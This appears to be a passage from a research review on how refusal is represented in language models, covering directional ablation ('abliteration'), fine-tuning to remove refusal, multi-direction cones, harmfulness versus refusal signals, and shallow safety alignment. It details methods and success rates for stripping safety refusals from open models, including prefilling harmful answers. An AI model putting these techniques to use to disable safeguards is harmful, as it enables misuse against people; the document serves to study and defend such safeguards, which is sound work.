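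More specifically, ablation might damage a model's grasp of right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Ablation reduced the refusal rate from 25% to 0%, while the model's score for judging moral scenarios barely changed (0.73 versus 0.75). A linear probe could still identify moral content in the activations with 100% accuracy. The direction therefore seems to carry very little of what the model has learned about morality. The test would be stronger if the model had refused more than a quarter of the requests before ablation.

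Some versions of the edit do more damage to a model's other abilities. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared several versions of the permanent edit, which open-source developers call "abliteration", on recent models. One version removed more refusal than the version it was based on, but it reduced Gemma-4-31B's average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following by 21.4 points, and OLMo-2-32B's by 8.1. The finding of "little side effect" therefore holds only for particular edits to particular models, and an attacker may have to try a few versions.

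A model that has stopped refusing may also be less useful to an attacker than its compliance suggests. Young cites an experiment in which removing one vector raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. Ablation reduces refusal without adding capabilities, so an attacker gets only the help the model was already able to give.

### Did the finding add anything to fine-tuning?

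By April 2024 researchers already knew that a short fine-tuning run could remove refusal from open weights. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) collects the published figures. One run used a hundred malicious examples and an hour of computing on a GPU, the type of chip that runs these models. Another reduced the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter chat model to about 1% for less than $200. Developers had also released a base version, without safety training, of every model in the refusal experiment. For these reasons, Arditi and colleagues concluded in the forum post that publishing their method created no new risk.

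Critics on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, asked whether the same facts made the finding unimportant. One argued that anyone who only wanted to remove refusal, and could use any method, would choose fine-tuning. Because the post didn't compare ablation with a well-tuned alternative, this critic didn't count it as evidence that studying a model's internals is useful. Another questioned the choice to study refusal, because a chat model that does what its user asks isn't obviously misaligned.

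Defenders answered that the researchers had at least chosen refusal, a behaviour people already cared about, before looking for its direction. Researchers who search a model for anything they can interpret may find only the tidy cases. One author conceded that the technique might be somewhat worse than fine-tuning, and saw its advantage mainly where memory or computing power is scarce, because ablation needs no backward passes. Arditi and colleagues are more confident in the version of the paper published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where they call the edit "simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning".

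Many users seem to have adopted the method. In a later comment on the post, one of the paper's supervisors counted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three had more than 100,000 downloads each. The supervisor had expected anyone who wanted an unrestricted model to fine-tune one instead, and writes "I was wrong on that one". The supervisor attributes the method's popularity to its low cost and to the libraries and tutorials that other people built, but adds that unrestricted open models would have been available even without it.

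This answers the complaint that nobody would use the method, but the comparison with fine-tuning still matters for the larger argument. Going from $200 to $5 is a 40-fold saving, yet almost any attacker could already afford $200. Refusal was cheap to remove before anyone knew about the direction, so the direction can explain that low cost only if fine-tuning exploits the same structure, which is premise 4.

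### Refusals that survive

Chat models decline requests for many reasons, and the 2024 experiment covered only harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) also covered requests that exceed a model's abilities, that assume it has a body or feelings, or that are too incomplete or vague to answer. In three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, ablating the safety direction ended most refusals on safety grounds and most mistaken refusals of harmless requests. But the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

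When they computed the direction from a mixture of all eleven prompt sets in their study, ablating it suppressed refusal broadly. How much refusal one direction controls therefore depends partly on which refusals went into the average. An attacker who cares only about harmful requests can use the narrower direction just as well, and may prefer it, because a model that no longer flags unanswerable questions is less useful.

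*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B by suppressing features learned with a sparse autoencoder. Suppressing one group cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model itself at 100%. Suppressing a different group cut refusals of questions about the model to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Suppressing random features changed neither rate.

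The drop to 35% is less dramatic than it looks because that figure comes from counting stock phrases. When a language model classified the same replies, formal refusals fell from 65% to 40% and deflections rose from 35% to 50%, leaving only 10% of replies that were neither. Most of the change was in how the model declined. Much of this change would count as successful removal under a phrase count, so results based only on phrase counts probably overstate what ablation does.

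### Newer and larger models

Arditi and colleagues warned in 2024 that later models might behave differently because they would be larger and might be trained differently. The developer of one removal method has since reported that ablation often fails on the latest models. Young tested this with 972 harmful prompts on five pairs of open models, each made up of an older and a newer release. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused before editing, and the average share it refused after editing with several methods that remove one or a few directions.

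| Older → newer release | Refused before editing | Refused after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 77% → 90% | 31% → 42% |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88% → 89% | 61% → 66% |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83% → 84% | 21% → 58% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 56% → 74% | 14% → 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72% → 89% | 25% → 42% |

Young modelled the variation between repeated runs in two ways, and only OLMo's increase was clearly larger than that variation under both. The newer Mistral model refused more than its predecessor before editing and about as much afterwards, so if anything the edit affected it more. Gemma's small increase came entirely from one set of prompts asking for malicious code, where refusal after removal rose by 49 points, but it fell by 7 on the other prompts. These results don't look like a general trend towards models that resist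 ablation.

Much more refusal remains after removal than the 2024 results would suggest, but these figures don't show what a determined attacker could achieve. Young gave every method the same limited search and rejected edits that changed the model's responses to harmless prompts too much. The averages also include methods that worked poorly. For Qwen2.5-32B, remaining refusal ranged from 4% to 47% depending on the method, and an attacker needs only one that works. Young also tested eight edited models that others had posted publicly. Four refused less often than Young's best edit of the same model, in one case 1.4% of prompts compared with 14.0%.

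Size doesn't seem to protect models either. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) studied 24 open models of up to a trillion parameters. How much refusal fell depended on the model and the subject of the request but not on the model's size, and MMLU scores hardly changed. Shi and colleagues reduced refusal in a 320-billion-parameter model by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven sets of harmful requests, although the model still refused some requests involving violence, sexual content and hate after every edit they tried.

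The OLMo pair is the most relevant to linear structure because Young also tested a method that fits its weight changes by optimization, without estimating a refusal direction. On Olmo-3.1-32B, this method left refusal at 11%, compared with an average of 58% for the methods that remove directions. So one of the models that best resisted the removal of directions was vulnerable to another edit with a similar search budget. This is some evidence against premise 5, that a safeguard without this simple structure would take attackers much more effort to defeat.

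This evidence isn't strong, because it rests on one run per model, and in the larger Qwen pair the optimized edit left 40% refusal on the newer release, compared with 6% on the older one. The optimized edit also changed only a limited number of directions in each part of the network it altered, so refusal in Olmo-3.1-32B may still depend on fairly few directions, even if a difference in means doesn't find them.

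## Is refusal one direction, several, or not linear at all?

Subtracting one average from another always gives a single direction, so the 2024 experiment couldn't show whether a model uses more than one. Researchers have since found several, using methods that can return more than one. Whether this is a problem for premise 2, that a few directions control refusal, depends on how a model combines these directions.

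### Searching for directions by gradient descent

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) first defines two properties that a refusal direction should have. The first, monotonic scaling, is that adding more of the direction to the model's activations makes the model steadily more likely to refuse. The second, surgical ablation, is that ablating the direction makes the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, without changing how it responds to harmless ones.

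With this definition, a computer can score any direction by a penalty, which is high if the model still refuses harmful requests after ablation, if it still answers harmless requests after addition, or if ablation changes its replies to harmless requests. The search starts from a random direction and adjusts it with gradients until the penalty is low, while the model's weights stay fixed.

In models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ablating the optimized directions stopped refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means, and it lowered TruthfulQA scores less. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 with the difference in means but only to 56.7 with the optimized direction. Across the models, the drop was 40% smaller on average with the optimized directions. So part of the drop in TruthfulQA scores in earlier experiments seems to come from an imprecise direction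 rather than from the loss of refusal itself.

Next, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for several perpendicular directions and required every mixture of them without negative weights to work too. The set of all such mixtures is called a cone. With two directions, it is the quarter of a plane between them. They tested 256 random directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model. The weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models. This may be because small models have less room for perpendicular directions. The residual stream has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version.

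### How a model combines its signals

A model with several refusal directions can stop refusing when it loses just one. Suppose a harmful request produces two signals, each of strength 4, on perpendicular axes, while a harmless request produces neither. Model A refuses if the signals sum to more than 6, and Model B refuses if either signal is above 3. Removing one direction leaves a single signal of 4, so Model A stops refusing the harmful request while Model B still refuses it.

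| Direction removed | Signals left | Model A (sum above 6) | Model B (either above 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 4 | Refuses | Refuses |
| First axis | 0 and 4 | Complies | Refuses |
| Second axis | 4 and 0 | Complies | Refuses |
| Diagonal between the axes | 0 and 0 | Complies | Complies |

Both models have two refusal directions, but only B's are redundant, so B can still refuse when one is removed. A's second direction gives an attacker another way to stop the model from refusing.

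As the last row shows, even B's redundancy fails if the two signals always have equal strength, like the copies on 100 axes in the earlier example. The difference in means is then the diagonal, and removing it removes both signals. Redundancy protects a model only if the signals vary separately. If some harmful requests gave signals of 4 and 12 and others gave 12 and 4, the difference in means would still be the diagonal. But removing it would leave −4 and 4, or 4 and −4, so B would still refuse.

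Model A also has a refusal cone. If (a, b) is any direction of length 1 between the two axes, removing it lowers the sum from 8 to 4 − 8ab, which is never above 4. Adding the same direction to a harmless request raises the sum. Every direction between the axes therefore controls refusal, even though refusal depends only on the sum. If the activations have two more axes that these requests don't use, we can choose four perpendicular directions such that removing any one of them lowers the sum to 6, which is no longer enough for a refusal. So a cone of several dimensions doesn't show that a model has several mechanisms for refusing, because partly reducing one signal may be enough to prevent refusal.

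### Perpendicular directions can affect each other

Removing a direction from an activation doesn't change the activation's component along a perpendicular direction at that point in the model. But later layers can make the strength along one direction depend on the other. Suppose a request has strength 4 along direction A and 3 along direction B, and a later layer adds half of A's strength to B, raising B to 5. If an attacker removes A before that layer, B stays at 3.

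Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of link in real models. They optimized a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, then ablated each direction and measured how strongly the activations still pointed along the other. In later layers, ablating either direction made the activations point less strongly along the other.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard called representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer checked. Searching with this requirement, they found several directions that were independent of the difference in means and of each other. Ablating any one of them stopped more refusals than ablating a random direction, although those found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together stopped more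 refusals, and ablating four stopped more than ablating the difference in means. Combining differences in means from several layers brought no such improvement.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms produce refusal. Their results suggest that these directions aren't copies of one signal, but they don't suggest much redundancy. When ablating one independent direction makes the model answer a request, the other signals remain, so they weren't enough to cause a refusal without it. For those requests, the model behaves more like A than like B. The search may also have missed some mechanisms because, as the researchers acknowledge, they optimized every direction towards the same example replies.

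### Different reasons for refusing

Models could also have different directions for different kinds of refusal. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of eleven sets of prompts, which range from crime and hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions for safety and content rules were more similar to each other than to those for vague or impossible requests.

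Adding any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. The test set contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and each model had originally refused half of each kind. Adding any of the directions at high strength made Gemma-2-9B refuse at least 92% of both kinds. Differences are hard to detect when a model refuses almost everything, but the directions also had similar effects at lower strengths. They differed mainly in the wording of the refusals. A direction from requests that treat the model as human led to refusals about not being human, while one from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion.

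Removing the directions gave less uniform results. In Llama-3-8B, removing a direction computed from a single set ended between 14% and 39% of refusals on a shared pool of prompts, compared with 70% for a direction computed from all eleven sets. The exact figures may be unreliable, because they are hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that removing the safety direction alone ended most refusals on safety grounds.

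Still, we'd expect this pattern if a model refuses whenever any one of several reasons applies. Having several reasons protects against an attacker only if the same request triggers more than one of them. A clear request for help with fraud doesn't trigger the signal for vague questions, so that signal won't keep the model refusing after an attacker removes the harm signal.

Mistaken refusals seem harder to capture with a single direction than correct ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied cases where Llama-3.1-8B refused a harmless task, such as translation, because the text mentioned something dangerous. The direction for these refusals differed from task to task, and on average it overlapped only partly with the direction for refusing harmful requests (a cosine similarity of about 0.4). Ablating that direction cut refusals of harmful requests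 from 68% to 20%, but it reduced mistaken refusals by less.

By contrast, Joad and colleagues found that ablating the safety direction ended most mistaken refusals. They used harmless questions that sound dangerous, which may be harder for a model to distinguish from real harmful requests than a translation task is. In both studies, the refusals that developers most want to keep were among the easiest to remove with one direction.

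### A main direction and the signals behind it

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for the directions in which safety training changes a model's activations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. This reduced the average harmfulness of its replies to them from 0.65 to 0.05. They then fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from the activations before this training to those after it, and found the directions in which the map changed the activations most.

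In later layers, one dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it eliminated the trained model's ability to do so. Smaller, secondary directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks. One responded to words that set up a fictional scenario, and it weakened the main direction. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks, and it strengthened the main direction. When Pan and colleagues removed a direction that responded to one type of jailbreak, the model stopped refusing that type but still refused others. Suppressing most of the secondary directions while leaving the main one intact also reduced refusal.

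This resembles the earlier example in which 100 detectors feed into one final axis, and removing that axis is enough. But the evidence comes mainly from one model, and the method detects only what the extra training changed. It would miss any other ways of recognising plainly harmful requests that Llama already had.

### Judging harm and declining to help

A model might represent the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after formatting markers added by the chat system. They focused mainly on cases where the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, because only in these cases do harmfulness and refusal differ. When the model answered a harmful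 request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first point and a refusal direction from the second. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of around 0.1 according to the researchers' slides. Adding either one to a harmless request could make the model refuse it, so the researchers needed another test to tell the two apart.

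In this test, the model had to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if not. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because the model has to give an agreeable answer about a harmful request. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction to a harmless request generally left the answer at "No", and adding it to a harmful request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

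The refusal direction therefore seems to push the model towards words of refusal, whatever those words mean in context. It's less clear whether Zhao and colleagues are right that the direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because a strong push towards "No" could hide a change.

A harmfulness direction measured at the end of an instruction probably also mixes harmfulness with details of how the request ends. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured such a direction in models from 75 training runs and found that in 71 of them, the readings depended largely on which token came last. But the last token doesn't fully explain the readings, since models trained on the same data recipe still gave similar ones after a correction for it, with an average correlation of 0.74 across 21 recipes.

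If harmfulness and refusal are separate, ablating the refusal direction may leave a model able to recognise a harmful request but unable to refuse it. This would fit Reblitz-Richardson's finding that an ablated model's activations still contained its moral distinctions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that harmfulness directions varied more between types of risk than refusal directions did, as they would if many different judgements of harm fed into a common decision to refuse.

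### Danger or wording?

A difference in means picks up every systematic difference between two sets of prompts, including their style. If the harmful prompts are mostly blunt instructions and the harmless ones are more varied, the direction between them will partly reflect bluntness.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that a linear probe's high accuracy can be misleading. Probes trained to recognise harmful requests from a model's activations were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from their training datasets, but often failed on other datasets. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B recognised only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

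To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests with harmless content but the same sentence structure. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When they rephrased the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. A simple classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original test.

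This is strong evidence against relying on such probes to detect danger. It is weaker evidence about what causes refusal, because a probe shows only what information is present, while ablation shows what the model relies on.

Part of what the refusal direction represents seems to be the style of the reply. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports an experiment with only ten questions about Gemma-2-9B's own instructions, which the model already refused to answer. Adding the harm direction raised safety language, such as "harmful" and "illegal", from 2.6 to 10.4 matches per 100 tokens. Random directions gave between 1.1 and 2.2. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, so the main change was in how it explained its refusals. In a small model, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks the refusal direction down into features for hedging,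 official language, politeness and apology.

An attacker with white-box access needs to know only that removing the direction stops refusals. Whether it tracks danger or wording matters much more to a developer who wants to use it to detect dangerous requests.

### Straight lines that miss zero, and curves

Directional ablation sets an activation's component along the refusal direction to zero, but zero may not mean "no refusal". In the earlier three-number example, this component is 1.4 for the average harmless request, (1, 1, 1), and 6.4 for the average harmful one, so setting it to 0 takes it below its normal level for a harmless request.

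Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that we should measure refusal from the harmless average instead. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant sets the starting point. Their edit removes the existing component and then puts back the harmless average's component:

new activation = old activation − its component along r + the harmless average's component along r

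For the activation (6, 2, 1), plain ablation gives (1.2, −1.6, 1). The affine edit gives (2.32, −0.76, 1), whose component along the direction is 1.4, the average for harmless requests. Then adding the full difference in means raises that component to 6.4, the average for harmful requests.

Marshall and colleagues tested the affine edit on ten open models. Its results differed most from those of plain ablation in a version of RWKV, a recurrent network that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Plain ablation made this model produce gibberish, while the affine edit gave coherent answers. In Llama 3 8B, the affine edit controlled refusal more consistently than adding the difference in means, but it worked best when they moved the component somewhat beyond the two averages. The averages therefore don't fully describe how the model decides whether to refuse. A more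 thorough method of erasing linear information didn't help, and Marshall and colleagues leave open whether complete control would need a non-linear edit.

The affine account still describes refusal with one direction and changes only where we put zero, so it is more a correction to linear encoding than an alternative to it.

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) go further in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, arguing that refusal has non-linear, multidimensional characteristics that differ between architectures and layers. They examined activations from six models in three families with PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and with t-SNE and UMAP, which map the activations so that similar ones tend to stay close together.

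Such maps are weak evidence about how a model makes decisions. t-SNE and UMAP distort larger distances to keep neighbours together, so they can bend or break up an arrangement that is straight in the original space. Even if the activations form curves, a few directions could still control refusal, as in the earlier example of two rings. Better evidence would be an experiment in which a non-linear edit stopped refusals that no comparable linear edit could stop.

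### Backup signals

The best evidence for real redundancy comes from *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, in which Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found refusal features that stay dormant until an experimenter suppresses earlier ones. They named these "hydra" features. In the two-signal example, the second signal would start at 0 and rise to 4 once the first was gone, so a model with B's rule would keep refusing.

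A backup like this helps against directional ablation only if it writes along a different direction from the original signal and can trigger a refusal without using the original direction. If it writes along the same direction, an attacker who ablates that direction at every layer removes both signals.

Some newer models may encode refusal redundantly, making it harder to remove. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports that removing one direction from Qwen3 8B and 14B produced harmful answers to fewer than a quarter of requests. Removing several directions raised this to as much as 73% in the 8B model but only 19% in the 14B model. Refusal in the 14B model may depend on more directions than the experiment removed, or on something that a few fixed directions can't capture.

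### Which senses of "linear" hold up?

Of the four claims, low-dimensional control has the best support. In many open models, removing one to five directions from a space of thousands of dimensions stops most refusals of harmful requests. The discovery of cones and secondary directions is consistent with this claim. However, removing five directions from Qwen3 14B left most refusals in place, which is a reason to doubt that the claim holds for every model.

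Linear encoding holds in a weaker form. A direction, measured from the right starting point, separates typical requests that a model refuses from typical ones that it answers. This is enough for premise 1, which is about that difference. It doesn't show that models represent danger itself along one direction, because the direction also reflects the decision to refuse, the wording of the reply and the style of the prompts.

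These experiments don't establish local linearity. Monotonic scaling means that refusal becomes more likely as the experimenter adds more of a direction, but the increase doesn't have to be proportional. It also doesn't show how small changes to a prompt affect refusal. The experiments don't show that safety training changes the weights in only a few directions, either. Pan and colleagues found a few dominant directions in the activations, but weight changes spread across much of the network can produce these.

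## Why does safety training leave refusal in so few dimensions?

The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so a model has room for a separate refusal direction for every kind of harmful request, like the model with 100 axes in the earlier example. Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to produce such a model. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, suggests this is because most of the refusals that models learn from begin with the same word.

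### The push from the first word

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example replies. At each position the loss is high if the model gives a low probability to the next word of the example. (Models actually predict tokens, but whole words make the argument easier to follow.) To get these probabilities, the model takes the dot product of its final activation with an output vector for each word. For the first word of a refusal, the gradient of the loss at the last layer is

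gradient = −(output vector of that word) + (average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities)

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation towards the refusal word and away from the words the model expected.

Suppose a model can begin its response with only three words, "I", "Sure" and "Unfortunately", whose output vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For one harmful request, it gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the example refusal begins with "I", the push from training is (1, 0, 0) − (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) = (0.9, −0.8, −0.1). For a second request, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the push is (0.8, −0.7, −0.1). The two pushes have a cosine similarity above 0.99, even if one request is about fraud and the other about explosives.

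If the second refusal begins with "Unfortunately" instead, its push becomes (−0.2, −0.7, 0.9), and the similarity falls to 0.21. It stays above zero because both pushes still point away from "Sure". Varied openings therefore make the pushes less alike, but all refusals still push the model away from the answer it was about to give.

### Stable rank

Labunets measures this concentration with stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors spreads over. Stable rank is the sum of the vectors' squared lengths, divided by the largest part of that sum that lies along any single direction. It equals 1 if the vectors all lie on one line.

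Now write the first word of each training refusal as a list with a 1 for that word and a 0 for every other word. Labunets proves that

stable rank of the first-word targets = 1 ÷ (frequency of the most common first word)

With 80 examples, the squared lengths add up to 80. If every refusal has the same opening, all 80 lie along one axis, and the stable rank is 80/80 = 1. With four equally common openings, 20 lie along each axis, and the stable rank is 80/20 = 4. Rare openings add little to the stable rank. If 65 refusals begin with "I" and three other openings account for 5 each, it is only 80/65, or about 1.2.

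Real chat models can be even more repetitive. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", while a Gemma 7B chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable". Training refusals with the same pattern would have a first-word stable rank of at most 1.04. We can't check this directly for most official chat models because their developers don't disclose the alignment data, as *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) points out.

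This calculation applies to the last layer, but ablation works best with directions from the middle of the network. If every example's gradient passed back through the same linear map, and the map stretched no direction more than 1.5 times as much as any other, the stable rank could change by at most a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. In a real transformer, the map differs from prompt to prompt, so Labunets measured the change in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from Ai2. The stable rank of the gradients was 1.9 to 2.5 times higher at a middle layer than at the last. A stable rank that is very low at the last layer is therefore still fairly low in the middle.

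### What happened in OLMo-2

Ai2 released this model at five stages of training, so researchers can see when a refusal direction appears. Labunets computed a difference in means at each stage, using 60 harmful prompts. The base model, which had only been pretrained, rarely refused, and ablating the direction changed almost nothing. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly every prompt, and ablation stopped some of these refusals. The direction changed little in the later stages, which used preference pairs and reinforcement learning.

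But ablation can't stop refusals that a model doesn't make, so the base model could have had a direction that it rarely used. Stable rank also can't explain why ablation worked much better after the later stages than after supervised fine-tuning alone, because it was about the same in both cases. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in models built on Llama-3.1-8B. Ablation reduced refusal from 99% to 79% in a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and from 98% to 1% in Meta's finished chat model. Labunets's derivation doesn't cover the losses that developers use in the later stages.

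Labunets also tested whether the loss on the first word moves activations along the refusal direction. For each harmful prompt, Labunets took one tiny training step, recorded how the activation changed, and restored the weights. Steps towards a refusal moved the average activation one way along that direction, and steps towards compliant replies or random English words moved it the other way. The changes had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, as did the differences between the harmful prompts' activations and the harmless average. With 60 prompts, the stable rank could have been as high as 60.

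These results fit the explanation, but they come from a finished model. Once a model uses a direction to produce refusals, we expect that any step that raises the probability of refusal will move activations along that direction, regardless of what created it.

Activations can also vary in many directions even when their stable rank is low. Suppose 80 activations share a component of length 3, and each also has a component of length 1 along a direction of its own. The squared lengths add up to 800, of which about 721 lies along one direction, so the stable rank is about 1.1. The activations still differ from one another along 80 other directions, and a later layer could use any of them.

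### Changing the openings

Experiments that vary the first words of refusals provide better evidence. In one, Labunets kept the model fixed and chose sets of 80 harmful prompts whose refusals in the training data had between 1 and 16 different first words. Sets with more first words had activations with a higher stable rank, and ablation was somewhat less effective on them. However, the prompts also differed between sets, and more varied prompts might spread out the activations by themselves.

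A fine-tuning experiment avoided this problem by using the same 40 harmless chemistry questions throughout. Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse them with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings, and compared the copies once each refused at least 60% of the questions. Again, copies with more openings had a higher stable rank, and ablation reduced their refusals less. At different points in training, ablation reduced refusal by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16.

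Varied openings reduced the effect of ablation but didn't eliminate it. By the lemma, the first-word targets with 16 openings had a stable rank of 40/3, or about 13, yet removing one direction still ended a large share of refusals. This may be because training on any of the refusals still pushed the model away from the same expected answers. The model had also learned to refuse before the experiment, so fine-tuning may have partly connected chemistry to an existing refusal direction.

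The evidence comes from one model with a billion parameters and small sets of English prompts. Labunets tested each direction on the same prompts used to compute it, which favours the attacker, and removed only one direction at a time. If a model has four refusal directions, an attacker might remove all four, and these experiments don't show how well that would work.

### Safety that is only a few tokens deep

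Looking only at the first word makes sense because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues found this pattern and call it shallow safety alignment. They gave chat models and their base versions the same harmful answers and compared the probabilities each assigned to every next token. The differences were much larger at the start of the answer than later. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat models often continued it, and the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied beginning got longer.

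Base models mostly complete a refusal once it has been started. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but when Qi and colleagues supplied the first few words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. For Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by teaching a model to begin a refusal.

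Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove that training concentrates on the opening if the base model can already predict the rest. The gradient formula above shows why. If the model gives the next word a probability of 0.98 and two alternatives 0.01 each, the push is about 0.02 long, compared with 1.2 for the first word in the earlier example. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason: early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive gradients from many parts of the loss.

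The proof assumes that the base model gives each later word a probability close to 1. Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in two Llama models and found that the average levelled off much lower, nearer 0.5. Later words therefore still affect training, and a refusal can contain hundreds of them, but Labunets's calculation leaves them out. They probably vary more between refusals than the first word does, which would make their effects on training less alike.

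Shallowness describes where in the reply safety training has its effect, while low dimensionality describes how many directions carry that effect. A model trained on many different openings could be shallow without depending on a single direction. But when training concentrates on the first word and that word is nearly always the same, much of the training signal pushes for the same change at one position. Labunets, following Arditi and colleagues, measured the refusal direction at that position.

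Neither property has to be permanent. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppresses unsafe replies well beyond the opening. Training data can also directly determine what an opening word does, as an experiment on reasoning shows. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay", a common first word in worked solutions, with "chicken" throughout a training set for OLMo-3-7B. When they made the model begin its answers with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 2.4% when trained on the original text.

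They didn't edit the data on refusals, but they found that refusal in the base model depends heavily on how the reply begins. When the reply started with an apology, the model refused harmful and harmless requests alike. With two other openings that differed only in punctuation and spacing, it gave harmful answers to 42.4% and 0.2% of unsafe requests.

### What base models already have

Safety training builds on refusal behavior that base models already have. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found that three base models refused an average of 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the matching chat models. In two of the three base models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the chat model's refusal direction also controlled refusal. More recent base models vary widely. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports refusal rates of 97.5% for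 a Qwen model, 47.5% for a Llama model and 29.5% for a Ministral model.

These refusals might come from repetitive data. Newer models are trained on web text that includes ChatGPT's stock refusals, and some developers add instruction data to pretraining. The third model that Kissane and colleagues tested, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT. It refused about half of harmful requests, often by claiming not to understand, and ablation didn't stop these refusals. We'd expect this result if stock refusals produce the single direction. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, and Kissane and colleagues say they haven't shown that leaked ChatGPT text is the cause.

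Base models also distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues found that a chat model's refusal direction already separates the two in the base version. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on base models to detect harmful requests stayed about as accurate on later chat and reasoning models, although the direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees (a cosine similarity of about 0.82).

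The direction that controls refusal seems to change more. When Du and colleagues removed the base model's refusal direction from the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the chat model still refused 95% of harmful requests. When they removed the chat model's own direction, it refused only 1%. A likely explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to recognise harm, and safety training then builds or strengthens the connection between harm and refusal. In that case, varied refusal openings could spread that connection across more dimensions while leaving the older harm signal concentrated. If refusal still depended on that signal, removing it could stop most refusals.

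### A product of the training data?

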